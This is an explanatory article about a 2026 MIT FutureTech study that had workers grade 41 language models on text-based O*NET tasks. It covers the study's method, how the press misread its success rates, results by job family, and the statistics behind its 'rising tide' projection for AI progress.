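# The MIT study projecting how well AI could do text-based work by 2029

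## What the study said and what the headlines left out

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems that take in text and produce text. In April 2026 nine researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported how often these models can do ordinary paid tasks well enough that a manager would accept the result without changes. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used tasks from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations and their tasks. The researchers had 41 models answer written examples of the tasks, and people who had worked in the same occupations graded the answers from 1 to 9. The researchers projected that models would reach success rates of 80 to 95 percent on most of the tasks by 2029 if progress kept its recent pace. In July they revised the paper using far more grades and projected 88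 to 97 percent by 2030.

The title contrasts two patterns of AI progress. In a crashing wave, models go abruptly from failure to success on a narrow set of tasks, and the people who do those tasks get little warning. In a rising tide, success rates climb gradually on tasks of every length. The researchers concluded that text-based work mostly follows the rising tide pattern. By contrast, they interpreted earlier measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI models, as evidence of crashing waves.

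All nine authors belong to MIT FutureTech, which was formed jointly by MIT's computer science laboratory and its Initiative on the Digital Economy, according to Murray's *How will AI automation hit*. Matthias Mertens led the study, and Neil Thompson, the senior author, directs the group. The money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, and from "a technology company" that the authors do not name, so outsiders cannot tell whether that company sells a model that the workers graded.

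### The two versions

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) kept the title *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* for the revision but dropped "preliminary" from the subtitle. By then they had more than three times as many evaluations, each of which was one worker's grade for one model's answer.

| | April version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks graded | over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Evaluations | 17,205 | 60,845 |
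| Answers at grade 7 or more (minimally sufficient) | 60% | 60% |
| Answers at grade 8 or more (average worker's quality) | about 49% | 49.7% |
| Answers at grade 9 (superior) | 26% | 27% |
| Projected success rate at grade 7 or more | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

The 26 percent comes from MIT's press release, *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026). The 49 percent is read off the curve the authors fitted to the April data, and the arithmetic is at the end of this section.

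Tripling the data hardly changed the shares. July's projection is higher than April's mostly because it extends a year further. For a task that takes a person two and three-quarter hours, the April equation gives a success rate of about 88 percent at the start of 2029, and the July equation gives about 90. The outlook for superior-quality work changed more. In April the authors expected comparable success rates at that quality to take several years longer. In July they projected 78 to 91 percent for superior quality by 2030, and 85 to 96 percent for the quality of an average worker.

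### What the percentages count

In the study, a success rate is the share of AI answers that reach a given grade, usually 7. Much of the press took it for a share of tasks. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* said AI would be able to "handle 80% to 95% of text-based tasks by 2029", and Fortune's *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (Bove, 2026) said nearly the same. The authors wrote that most of the tasks they study could reach success rates of 80 to 95 percent, which is how ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) quoted them.

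The study's projected rates are averages over answers to tasks of a given length, not the share of tasks that a model can take over. At a rate of 90 percent, one answer in ten still needs edits or a fresh start. Those failures might be spread evenly across all the tasks or be concentrated in some, and the average would be the same. An employer therefore can't use the rate to choose ninety out of a hundred tasks to give to a model for good. Until the employer knows how the failures are distributed, somebody has to check the answers.

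The figure is also not a share of jobs. A job usually mixes text-based tasks with physical and interpersonal ones, which the authors left out. They did not measure employment either, though Axios opened its report by saying that AI is not going to replace workers en masse, "according to new research". In July the authors wrote of possible "substantial labor market disruption in the near future". Mertens told Murray that nobody should read the rates as implying that "a corresponding share of tasks can or should be automated today". In the survey the models received all the information they needed. In a workplace, that information may be scattered, costly to bring together or barred by regulation.

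News reports also misread the 60 percent as describing current AI systems. Digital Watch's *MIT study finds steady AI growth reshapes work*, for example, said current systems already complete roughly half to three-quarters of text-related tasks. The 60 percent is an average over all 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025. The oldest include GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. The authors class 21 of the 41 as small, with at most 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and one, Gemma 3 1B, has about one billion. The July version added grades but no newer models, so its most recent model was already about eleven months old.

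Frontier models, the best-performing ones available in a given period, did better than the average. In the July version, their success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The corresponding April figures rose from about 50 percent to about 65, but for tasks of three to four hours. Axios and Bove both reported the 65 percent without the task length, as if it applied to text-based work in general. Bove also mistook task length for the time a model had to do the work. Task length is the time a person would need, as estimated by the worker who graded the answers.

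Then there is the quarter of answers that were "superior". MIT's own release said that "only 26%" reached that grade, and Briefly's *New MIT jobs report* passed the phrase on. A reader could easily conclude that models did a quarter of the work well and the rest badly or barely. But grade 9 means better than an average worker in the occupation, and about half of the answers at least matched one. Subtracting the July shares from each other gives the full spread:

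- 27 percent of answers got a 9.
- About 23 percent got an 8.
- About 10 percent got exactly 7.
- The remaining 40 percent fell short and needed at least some editing.

The headline on Bove's article is wrong to say that AI is still just "minimally sufficient" most of the time. That was the least common of the three passing grades, and failure was four times as common.

Finally, the headlines left out that the forecast assumes models will keep improving at the rate of recent years. The authors call their projection an upper bound because they see reasons for a slowdown in computing power, hardware and algorithms. The term reflects their judgment that slower progress is likelier than faster progress, not a mathematical limit, so a reader who expects progress to speed up will not accept the projection as a bound.

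Some coverage also made progress sound slower than the authors do. Fortune (2026) wrote of a "slow, rising flood". *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, Krass's article for MIT's own Initiative on the Digital Economy, described "a slowly rising tide". The authors use "rising tide" to describe how evenly progress spreads across tasks, not how fast it happens. Thompson said in MIT's release that "tides could still rise quickly", and the authors rank the pace they measured among the faster estimates so far.

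### Why the number of tasks varied

The April coverage gave three different sizes for the study. Digital Watch reported over 3,000 tasks, Bove more than 11,000 and Axios 11,500. Krass gave both the 3,000 and 11,000 figures, a few paragraphs apart, as though they came from two surveys.

The larger task counts describe the whole pool, while the small one covers only what workers had graded so far. The researchers started with the 18,786 tasks in O*NET 29.2. They used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to pick out the 11,768 on which a language model could save a worker at least 10 percent of the time. They then dropped 232 for which they could not generate enough usable examples. That left 11,536 tasks, and workers are still grading examples of them. Each written example receives five grades, so the 17,205 grades in the April version cover 3,441 examples. At the planned two examples per task, the whole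 pool would take about 115,000 grades.

Reporters had some excuse, since one passage of the April version describes an evaluation of "more than 11,000 labor market tasks". The gap between the sample and the full pool mattered at the time because the early sample leaned toward white-collar and somewhat lower-paid occupations. Mertens and colleagues warned that occupations that are hard to survey may also be hard to automate, which would make the reported success rates too high. By July the workers had covered 57.6 percent of the pool, and the overall success rate was still 60 percent. That reduces the concern, though the occupations that are hardest to survey may be the last to be covered.

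The same screening step produced another figure in circulation, the "63%" of American workers' tasks that MIT's release called text-based. GPT-4 selected 11,768 of 18,786 task entries in a database, including tasks that are only partly text. Each entry counts equally, so a duty that fills half a working day has the same weight as one that comes up twice a year.

### Odds, log-odds and the logistic curve

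The authors' projections rest on an equation that works in log-odds, and the researchers they disagree with fit their data with one of the same kind. The idea takes two steps. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At a success rate of 60 percent they are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, or three successes for every two failures. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405. An even chance has log-odds of zero, and anything below an even chance has negative log-odds. To go back from log-odds *x* to a success rate *p*, the formula is

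p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A percentage can't go below 0 or above 100, but log-odds can rise or fall without limit, so a straight-line trend in log-odds never predicts an impossible success rate such as 104 percent. Log-odds of zero correspond to a success rate of 50 percent, and adding 1 three times raises the rate to 73 percent, then 88, then 95. Equal steps up add less as the rate nears 100 percent, and equal steps down subtract less as it nears 0. On a graph, this produces an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends, called the logistic curve.

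The study fits one such curve to task length. Each tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human changes the log-odds of success by a fixed amount, the duration slope, which is −0.27 in the July version. If the success rate on a task is 60 percent, the rate on one ten times as long is about 53 percent, because the log-odds fall from 0.405 to 0.135. A steeper slope would mean a sharper divide between short tasks that models nearly always manage and long ones that they nearly always fail.

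The missing April figure for average quality can be calculated from the same kind of curve. For grade 8 or more, the study's April estimate is log-odds of 0.62 − 0.30 × log₁₀(minutes). The median task in that data took two and a half hours, or 150 minutes. The base-10 logarithm of 150 is about 2.18, so the log-odds are about −0.03 and the success rate is 49 percent. At 150 minutes, the April curves for the other two grades give 60 and 26 percent. These match the shares in the table, which is a fair check on the method.

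The curve also explains why Mertens and colleagues expect a gap in time between high success rates and near-perfect ones. Going from 80 to 95 percent takes an increase of 1.56 in log-odds, and going from 95 to 99 takes 1.65, so at a steady pace the last four percentage points need slightly more time than the fifteen before them. Extending their trend, they project near-perfect success at average-worker quality by about 2035, though they are much less confident in this projection than in their figures for 2030.

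## How workers graded the models' answers

The grading procedure hardly changed between the paper's April version and its July version, which Mertens and colleagues dated July 21, 2026. The figures here come from the July version unless marked otherwise.

### From job descriptions to test questions

O*NET describes each occupation in short, general statements of its tasks. One for waiters reads, "Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes." Nobody can answer a statement like that, so the researchers needed to write concrete cases. They first had to exclude work that a text-only system cannot help with.

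The researchers asked GPT-4 to estimate how much less time each task would take a worker of average skill who had the most powerful language model available, at the same quality. GPT-4 sorted the tasks into five bands of time saved. The researchers gave surgery and hands-on equipment repair as examples of the lowest band (10 percent or less) and drafting emails as an example of the highest (above 75 percent). They kept the 11,768 tasks above the lowest band.

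A saving of 10 percent is a low threshold. Mertens and colleagues point out that an earlier study of the same kind, *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), required 50 percent. The lower threshold admits tasks that only partly involve text, such as laboratory work in which a model helps document the protocol. Even so, the share of tasks that passed differed widely between occupations. It was 94 percent in computer and mathematical jobs and 18 percent in construction and extraction.

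GPT-5 then wrote six instances, or concrete examples, of each remaining task. The researchers asked for each instance to describe one realistic situation in at most 150 words, and to be hard enough for an experienced worker but not framed like an exam. For manual and vocational jobs, they asked for plain language and, where possible, shorter text.

GPT-5 also checked the instances against three conditions:

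- A model could complete the instance by producing text alone. Drafting an email qualifies, but sending one does not.
- The instance contained all the information that a model would need.
- It stood for a meaningful part of the original task. The researchers illustrated this with a home health aide who helps clients bathe, eat and dress. Writing a procedure for helping clients eat covers at most a tenth of that duty, whereas drafting a user manual covers nearly all of a technical writer's.

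When an instance failed a condition, GPT-5 wrote a replacement, up to ten times. The remaining tasks had 69,216 instances in total. Each task had six, two meant for grading and four spares.

### How the models answered

The researchers gave all 41 models the same instructions, which were to take the role of someone in the occupation and answer in no more than 700 words, with headings or lists where they help. They set the limit to lighten the graders' work, and 84 percent of the answers were under 600 words. They used each model's default settings and did not tailor the instructions to any model, so that differences in the grades would come from the models. A firm that tailors its instructions to one model may get better answers.

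Of the 41 models, 21 are proprietary and 20 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. GPT-5 both wrote the instances and answered them, which may have helped it and its close relatives if models handle their own phrasing better. This can't have mattered much to the overall average, because 29 of the models come from companies other than OpenAI.

### Who graded, and how

The researchers recruited the graders on Prolific, an online platform where people take part in studies for pay. Data collection began on September 22, 2025, and the first wave ran into July 2026. Participants had to live in the United States and have at least six months' experience in the occupation. The experience requirement excluded 13.7 percent of those who tried to take part. The researchers could directly confirm the work histories of only some participants in some occupations, but those participants' responses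 did not differ meaningfully from the others'.

Each participant chose a task from a list for their occupation and read one instance of it. They then had to confirm that they understood the instance and that it was realistic and representative of the task. If they could not, they received a different one, and the researchers permanently removed any instance that a participant judged unrealistic or unrepresentative. No task ran out of instances this way. These checks kept out badly written questions, but work that can't fit into 150 words never reached the graders.

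The participant then graded five answers, each from a different model. Nobody told participants that AI had written the answers, so their opinions about AI could affect the grades only if they guessed. Afterwards, participants estimated how long the task would take a person and said whether they had enough information to judge. The researchers discarded the grades of those who said they didn't.

Until February 4, 2026, the survey showed the answers in a fixed order, which is a weakness because people may become stricter or more lenient as they read. The order was random from then on. The change made little difference to the average. For a task of median length, the fitted curves give a success rate of 59 percent for the earlier grades and 61 percent for the later ones.

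### Weeding out careless grades

People who take surveys for money sometimes click through without reading, so researchers insert attention checks. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* describes the two kinds the platform allows. One explicitly tells participants which option to select. The other presents a nonsensical statement, such as that the participant swims across the Atlantic to get to work, and an attentive person will disagree with it.

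The MIT researchers used four checks and excluded anyone who failed more than one, which removed 11.6 percent of participants. This is in line with the policy of the platform, Prolific, which lets researchers reject people in studies of five minutes or longer only if they failed at least two checks.

People who failed exactly one check therefore stayed in, and they supplied 24,680 of the 60,845 grades, or about 41 percent. On average they were about as strict as the others. For a task of median length, both groups' curves give a success rate of 60 to 61 percent. But they distinguished less sharply between older and newer models. Their odds of giving a passing grade rose by about 40 percent for each year later that a model came out, compared with about 51 percent among participants who passed every check. Less careful reading would have that effect, so these graders may have made progress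 look a little slower than it was.

Besides using attention checks to clean the data, the researchers removed people who gave nearly the same grade to every answer, estimated implausible task times, spent very little time on the pages or contradicted themselves. Altogether they excluded about 43 percent of the initial data and gathered replacements. In April the figure had been 34.6 percent, according to Mertens and colleagues.

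Because the study discarded so much data, its results depend partly on the exclusion rules. The rule against uniform grades is the most debatable, because a participant who honestly found all five answers equally good would give the same grades as one who carelessly clicked the same box five times. But honest ties should be uncommon, since the models range from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5.

### The scale from 1 to 9

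Participants graded each answer by how a hypothetical manager would see it. The nine grades form three groups of three.

| Grade | Group | What the answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not useful | A fresh start |
| 2 | Not useful | Changes to almost everything |
| 3 | Not useful | Changes to most elements |
| 4 | Useful with edits | Major edits |
| 5 | Useful with edits | Moderate edits |
| 6 | Useful with edits | Minor edits |
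| 7 | Useful as is | No edits to be minimally sufficient |
| 8 | Useful as is | No edits to be of average quality |
| 9 | Useful as is | No edits to be of superior quality |

The main success rate counts only grades of 7 or more, which 60 percent of the answers reached. An answer that needs a little polishing therefore counts as a failure, as does a worthless one. The tenth percentile grade was 4, so at most one answer in ten was "not useful". Since 40 percent of all answers failed, at least three-quarters of the failures were useful after editing. The mean grade for all answers was 6.92, which implies that the failures averaged about 5, the grade for moderate edits.

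An employer who needs output that requires no editing can use six in ten of the models' answers. If a worker is available to revise drafts, at least nine in ten are of some use, though revising one may sometimes take as long as doing the task from scratch.

### A restaurant bill

The waiter's task shows how one mistake can spoil an otherwise correct answer. A restaurant's payment system has failed at 5:45 p.m., and a party of five needs three separate checks. Appetizers are half price before six o'clock, and tax is 8 percent on food and 10 percent on alcohol. The party shared a plate of calamari, listed at $12, which must be split evenly between checks A and C. A person would need about five minutes to do this.

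The discount lowers the plate's price to $6, so each half costs $3. The researchers' appendix gives a good and a bad answer. In the bad one, each of the two checks has a $6 charge for half a plate, labeled as discounted, so together the guests would pay $12, the full menu price.

| | Bad answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Check A: food | $36.00 | $33.00 |
| Check A: tax on food | $2.88 | $2.64 |
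| Check A: two cocktails, with tax | $24.20 | $24.20 |
| **Check A: total** | **$63.08** | **$59.84** |
| **Check B: total** | **$8.76** | **$8.76** |
| **Check C: total** | **$13.08** | **$9.84** |

With tax, the mistake adds $3.24 to each of the two checks, so a waiter who handed them out would overcharge the table by $6.48. To catch the mistake, the waiter would have to redo the sums, which is the work the model was supposed to save. The rest of the bad answer is right, including the tax rates, the free nachos and the $15 gift card on check B. The participant who graded it noted factual errors. The instance also called for handwritten checks, so somebody would have to copy out even the good answer.

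Unlike this one, most of the tasks have no single right answer. Another instance calls for a hotel manager's weekend staff roster within a budget of 760 hours. The good answer lists every shift and gives the correct total of 514 hours. The bad answer includes only a statement that the roster is within budget. This is true, since its shifts total 402 hours, but the manager would have to add them up to check. The participant called this answer confusing and noted missing steps. Grades therefore reflect how usable an answer is as well as whether it is correct.

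A good answer can also leave work undone. A third instance calls for a computer training session that includes a quick-reference guide and a short quiz. The good answer has a detailed timetable, but it mentions the guide and the quiz without writing either.

### Results by type of work

Among O*NET's 22 job families, legal work had the lowest success rate, at 49.8 percent, and installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, at 69.0 percent. The screening shares in the table come from the April version by Mertens and colleagues, and the other figures come from the July version.

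| Job family | Tasks that passed the 10% screen | Grades | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 29% | 920 | 69.0% |
| Construction and extraction | 18% | 665 | 68.4% |
| Healthcare support | 42% | 1,060 | 68.0% |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 33% | 175 | 68.0% |
| Production | 26% | 1,425 | 67.9% |
| Building and grounds cleaning and maintenance | 35% | 355 | 66.8% |
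| Transportation and material moving | 42% | 1,110 | 66.0% |
| Personal care and service | 50% | 1,770 | 65.5% |
| Protective service | 53% | 925 | 64.9% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 62% | 5,235 | 64.9% |
| Food preparation and serving | 37% | 1,275 | 64.8% |
| Office and administrative support | 81% | 5,680 | 63.9% |
| Sales | 77% | 2,965 | 62.6% |
| Community and social service | 83% | 2,015 | 61.5% |
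| Educational instruction and library | 81% | 6,050 | 61.0% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 71% | 3,955 | 57.4% |
| Management | 91% | 6,510 | 56.0% |
| Computer and mathematical | 94% | 5,755 | 55.6% |
| Business and financial operations | 93% | 5,925 | 55.6% |
| Architecture and engineering | 84% | 2,725 | 55.1% |
| Life, physical and social science | 85% | 3,750 | 54.8% |
| Legal | 85% | 600 | 49.8% |

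Models did better in construction than in management because the researchers tested only tasks that are at least partly text, which are a minority in manual occupations. In repair work, they screened out 71 percent of the tasks before anyone wrote an instance, and they gave hands-on repair as an example of what to drop. The 69 percent therefore measures how well models handle the written part of a mechanic's job, not whether AI can fix a machine.

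The eleven job families where at most 62 percent of tasks passed the screen all have higher success rates than any of the other eleven. Those with the higher success rates supplied only about a quarter of the grades, so the overall figure of 60 percent mostly reflects office and professional work.

The written tasks in manual jobs are easier than those in law or engineering for reasons beyond the screening, probably including how GPT-5 wrote them. The researchers asked it to match each instance to the usual education and training for the occupation, and to keep those for vocational jobs plain and short. A legal instance is therefore meant to be harder for a model than one for a janitor. Task length contributes little. Legal tasks took people about twice as long as repair tasks on average, and at the study's overall slope for task duration, that accounts for roughly two of the 19 percentage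 points between them.

Some of the gap may also come from stricter standards in law, because people with legal experience graded the legal answers and people with repair experience graded the repair answers. Chance may play a part too, since each participant gave five grades at a time and the 600 legal grades amount to only about 120 sets, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The range was wider in the April version, and Krass gave it as 47 to 73 percent. The top figure, for repair work, was based on 120 grades. With 920 grades it fell to 69.0 percent, while the legal rate rose from 46.8 to 49.8 percent. Murray, writing about the July version, still put repair work above 70 percent. Because the rates average old and new models together, they show how well the models did in each type of work but not how fast they were improving. Murray nevertheless took the spread between occupations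 as a sign that AI is advancing faster in some than in others.

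## The case that AI improves gradually across most text-based work

Whether progress looks like a rising tide or a crashing wave depends mainly on the duration slope, which measures how much models' success rates fall as tasks get longer. Only a steep slope produces a narrow band of tasks that models are about to master. Mertens and colleagues found a shallow slope, and most of their argument follows from that. The figures below come from their July version unless marked otherwise.

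### How success falls with task length

The authors' first equation summarizes all 60,845 grades, old and new models together.

log-odds of success = 1.017 − 0.269 × log₁₀(task duration in minutes)

The first number is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The second is the duration slope, which takes about 6.6 percentage points off a success rate of 60 percent when a task is ten times as long. The equation gives these rates for tasks of ordinary lengths:

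| Task duration | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 63% |
| 8 hours | 57% |
| 40 hours | 53% |

The rate falls by only 12 points between half an hour of work and a full working week. Such a shallow slope is unlikely to be due to chance in the sample, because the slope's standard error is 0.017, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.30 to −0.24.

Two invented curves show why the slope matters for workers. On both, models start with a 50 percent success rate on one-hour tasks, but one curve has a slope of −3 and the other has the study's slope of −0.27. Models then improve until they do as well on any task as they used to do on one a tenth as long.

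| Task duration | Steep curve, before and after | Shallow curve, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 95% → 99.8% | 57% → 63% |
| 1 hour | 50% → 95% | 50% → 57% |
| 10 hours | 5% → 50% | 43% → 50% |
| 100 hours | 0.2% → 5% | 37% → 43% |

On the steep curve, models go from almost useless to right half the time for people with ten-hour tasks. People with hundred-hour tasks notice little, but the next improvement of the same size will affect them just as much. On the shallow curve, success rates rise by six or seven percentage points for everyone. METR's measurements lie between the two. Mertens and colleagues estimate METR's slope at −1.08, four times as steep as their own.

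### How fast the curve rises

To estimate how fast models are improving, which a shallow slope does not show, the authors fitted a second equation that adds each model's release date. They used only frontier models, which account for 31,596 of the grades.

log-odds of success = 0.438 + 0.411 × (years from January 1, 2023 to release) − 0.308 × log₁₀(task duration in minutes)

A model's log-odds of success are 0.411 higher for each year later it was released, which multiplies its odds by about 1.5. If one model succeeds 60 percent of the time, a model released a year later succeeds about 69 percent of the time.

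The gain in percentage points depends on the starting point. If *p* is the current success rate, the yearly gain is roughly

0.411 × p × (1 − p)

This comes to about 10 points at a success rate of 50 percent, 6.6 points at 80 percent, 2 points at 95 percent and less than half a point at 1 percent. Gains are therefore widespread only if most tasks have success rates in the middle of the range, and the shallow slope keeps them there. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, frontier models improved by 7.9 to 10 points a year on tasks lasting five minutes to 24 hours. According to the equation, success rates rose from about 69 to 79 percent on five-minute tasks and from about 51 to 63 percent on 24-hour tasks.

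Mertens and colleagues also calculate how long the failure rate takes to halve, which is 2.2 years for the shortest of these tasks and 2.8 years for the longest. These figures are for December 2024, the midpoint of the period, and would change if the trend continued. When failures are rare, the failure rate falls by almost the same factor as the odds of success rise, so the halving time would shorten toward 1.7 years. An employer would then see the success rate rise more slowly, even as the share of answers that need fixing halved faster. For example, an increase in the success rate from 90 to 95 percent is only five points, but it halves the number of answers that need fixing.

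The second equation allows newer models to raise the curve but not to change its slope, which assumes part of what the researchers want to show. They tested this assumption by letting the slope vary with the release date. The slope became shallower by 0.027 a year, with a standard error of 0.031, so the change is statistically indistinguishable from zero and there is no sign that the curve is getting steeper.

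### Newer models and larger models

AI companies can improve on a model by building a larger one, or by using better methods and data at the same size. The authors separated the two by comparing models released in 2025 with older ones, and models of more than 100 billion parameters with smaller ones. Their fitted curves imply the following leads in success rate:

| Task duration | Lead of newer over older models | Lead of larger over smaller models |
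|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8 points | 10 points |
| 1 hour | 9 points | 9 points |
| 8 hours | 9 points | 7 points |
| 40 hours | 9 points | 6 points |

Newer models outperform older ones by about the same margin at every task length. Larger models' lead over smaller ones shrinks as tasks get longer, but they keep more than half of it even on week-long tasks. The slopes of newer and older models are statistically indistinguishable, while those of larger and smaller models clearly differ. These results hold whether success requires a grade of at least 8 or a grade of 9.

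The comparisons by size and release date overlap, since 14 of the 25 newer models are large but only 6 of the 16 older ones are. When Mertens and colleagues included both factors together, the advantage of newer models on a one-minute task fell from 0.36 to 0.25 in log-odds. Some of the apparent benefit of a later release therefore comes from size. The remaining benefit does not appear to shrink on longer tasks.

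The comparison by size is the less reliable of the two. Developers do not disclose the size of some proprietary models, so the authors had to judge which group each belonged to. They classified OpenAI's o4-mini as large and GPT-5 mini as small.

In April the authors suggested that increasing model size alone may not be enough for long tasks, which may require extra training in how to combine steps. If so, broad, gradual improvement depends on how companies improve their models. Progress that came only from size would help most with short tasks, so success rates would fall more sharply as tasks got longer, and people who do short tasks would be affected first.

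### Differences among job families

Some kinds of work could have steep curves even if the average slope is gentle. In the April version, Mertens and colleagues found a slope statistically distinguishable from zero in only 6 of the 22 job families. The table shows the job families with the steepest slopes and some others, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the April standard errors.

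| Job family (April version) | Grades | Duration slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 485 | −0.93 | −1.46 to −0.40 |
| Architecture and engineering | 580 | −0.45 | −0.80 to −0.10 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 1,035 | −0.41 | −0.65 to −0.17 |
| Computer and mathematical | 1,955 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.07 |
| Office and administrative support | 1,865 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.03 |
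| Legal | 250 | −0.04 | −0.67 to 0.59 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 120 | −0.13 | −1.27 to 1.01 |

In personal care, a task ten times as long was about 23 percentage points less likely to succeed, starting from 60 percent. The authors called this a notable exception to the rising tide. In most other families the slope was small and could not be distinguished from zero, though it may not be zero. The interval for legal work includes both a slope more than twice as steep as the overall average and one on which models do better on longer tasks. The survey's 250 legal grades were too few to rule out either.

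By July the study had three and a half times as many grades, and 11 of the 22 slopes were distinguishable from zero. This is the expected result if longer tasks are slightly harder in most fields and the April sample was too small to show it. It weakens any claim that task length makes no difference in half the economy's text-based work, but not the claim that the difference is usually small. Even in April, the intervals for 20 of the 22 families excluded a slope as steep as METR's. The exceptions were personal care and repair, and the repair figure came from only 120 grades.

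### Why longer tasks fail more often

In the study, a model that succeeds on 60 percent of tasks of a given length succeeds on about 53 percent of tasks ten times as long. The decline would be much steeper if every extra minute of human work carried the same risk of a fatal error. The model would then have to complete ten stretches of the original length in a row without a fatal error, and its success rate would be 0.6 to the tenth power, or 0.6 percent.

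Mertens and colleagues offer a model of what may be happening instead, but they stress that it is only one possible explanation and that their results do not depend on it. In this model, a task is a chain of steps, each depending on the ones before it. The AI works through the steps until it makes a fatal error, and it succeeds if it reaches the end without one. In the restaurant bill, for example, a wrong price for the calamari makes the subtotal, the tax and the total wrong as well.

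The number of dependent steps, N, grows with the task's duration, T:

N = N₀ × T^γ

N₀ sets the number of steps in a very short task. The exponent γ (gamma) determines how quickly the number of dependent steps grows as tasks get longer. A task that takes ten times as long has ten times as many dependent steps if γ is 1, but fewer than twice as many if γ is 0.25. A long report may take a person days because there is a lot to write, even though only a few decisions affect everything that follows.

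The distance a given AI model gets before its first fatal error varies between attempts. The authors assume that the logarithm of this distance follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a spread of σ (sigma). The success rate then follows the kind of curve they fitted, with a duration slope of −γ/σ. Newer models get further along the chain on average, which raises the whole curve without changing its slope.

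The slope could therefore be shallow because long tasks have few extra dependent steps, or because the distance that AI models cover is very unpredictable. The survey measures only the ratio of γ to σ, but unpredictability alone can't explain the slope. If dependent steps grew in proportion to time, σ would have to be about 3.7. An AI model would then get at least 100 million times as far in its best quarter of attempts as in its worst quarter, which is hard to believe. Within this mathematical model, the number of dependent steps must grow much more slowly than the time a task takes.

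The authors explain the differences among job families the same way, arguing that slopes are steeper where the steps in longer tasks depend more on each other. This is plausible for engineering, where later calculations use the results of earlier ones. It is less obviously true of personal care, which had the steepest slope in April. The explanation is untested because nobody counted the steps in any of the tasks.

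### Checks on the shallow slope

The shallow slope might result from who graded the answers, which models they saw or how the survey presented them. Mertens and colleagues estimated the slope again in several ways:

| What the authors changed | Duration slope |
|---|---|
| Nothing (first equation) | −0.27 |
| Adjusted for graders' age, education, income and other traits | −0.24 |
| Also adjusted for differences between models | −0.25 |
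| Adjusted for graders' traits and differences between occupations | −0.17 |
| Adjusted for all of these | −0.17 |
| Only answers shown in a fixed order | −0.36 |
| Only answers shown in random order | −0.24 |

Comparing tasks within the same occupation makes the slope even shallower, so part of the original slope exists because occupations with longer tasks also have harder ones. The order of the answers mattered more than the other survey conditions, but the random order, which gives better data, produces the shallower slope. Even the fixed-order grades imply a drop of only about nine points when tasks are ten times longer.

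Question order could also have affected the results. In the main survey, participants estimated how long a task would take after reading the AI answers, and a poor answer might have made the task seem longer. Pilot participants gave the estimate first. Leaving out the pilot barely changes the slope, but the pilot makes up only 0.6 percent of the data, which is too little to show whether the order matters.

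The logistic curve might also impose its own shape on the data, so the authors tried the complementary log-log curve, which follows from assuming that fatal errors arrive at random, at a rate that may change during a task. It gave a similarly shallow relationship. They also grouped the tasks by length and drew a straight line through the groups' average success rates, which requires no theory about errors. Depending on the number of groups, the line falls by 5 to 6.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in duration.

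Data from outside the survey are also consistent with gradual improvement. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on users' tasks with the time a person would need to do them. The model succeeded half the time on tasks of about 3.5 hours when customers used it through Anthropic's programming interface, and on tasks of about 19 hours when they used the Claude.ai website. In METR's tests, the same model succeeded half the time on two-hour tasks. If success rates fall as slowly with task length as they do in the MIT study, a difference of five percentage points is enough to account for the gap between 3.5 and 19 hours. However, Anthropic's methods differ from those of both research groups, and the task length at which a model succeeds half the time does not show how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

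The study looked for waves mainly along one dimension, task length, and none of these checks addresses that more basic limitation. Length is a poor guide to whether a particular answer will pass, so other features must matter more, and models could still improve abruptly along one of those. In *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, an article with Damian Saccocio, Thompson (2026) acknowledges that a two-thirds success rate does not reveal whether the failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated in some.

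The average success rate would climb smoothly, like a rising tide, even if models mastered each task suddenly but at a different time. Workers would then experience a crashing wave when models mastered their main task. The survey cannot rule this out, because each written example received only five answers, each from a different model. Nobody measured how reliably one model handles one task, or how that reliability changes from release to release.

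The MIT study compared older and newer models on tasks that both had attempted, and the newer models' gains were similar in most job families. This makes it unlikely that AI is improving suddenly in one whole field while making little progress in the others. The comparison is weaker evidence about jobs that consist mostly of one or two tasks.

### Time to prepare but few places to hide

One of the authors' two policy conclusions is that people can see the change coming. In Brookings' *AI and Economic Mobility* (2026), the transcript of a June event at the Washington think tank, Thompson compares workers to people walking along a seashore. A wave occasionally drenches a few of them without warning, but if the water rises around everyone, a person in it up to the waist knows to worry sooner than someone with wet ankles. Thompson argues that governments and businesses can watch AI get a little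 better at an occupation's work each year and plan a transition for its workers. Mertens likewise told Murray, "Because the change is gradual, there is a window to adapt."

The less comforting conclusion is that few text-based tasks would protect workers from AI for long. On the study's curve for frontier models, a worker who moved from half-hour tasks to week-long ones would gain about 17 months before the success rate returned to its earlier level. If models failed at long tasks, the same move would keep the worker safe for years. Changing fields does not help much more. The gap between legal work and repair work, the job families with the lowest and highest success rates, equals about two years of progress at the average pace.

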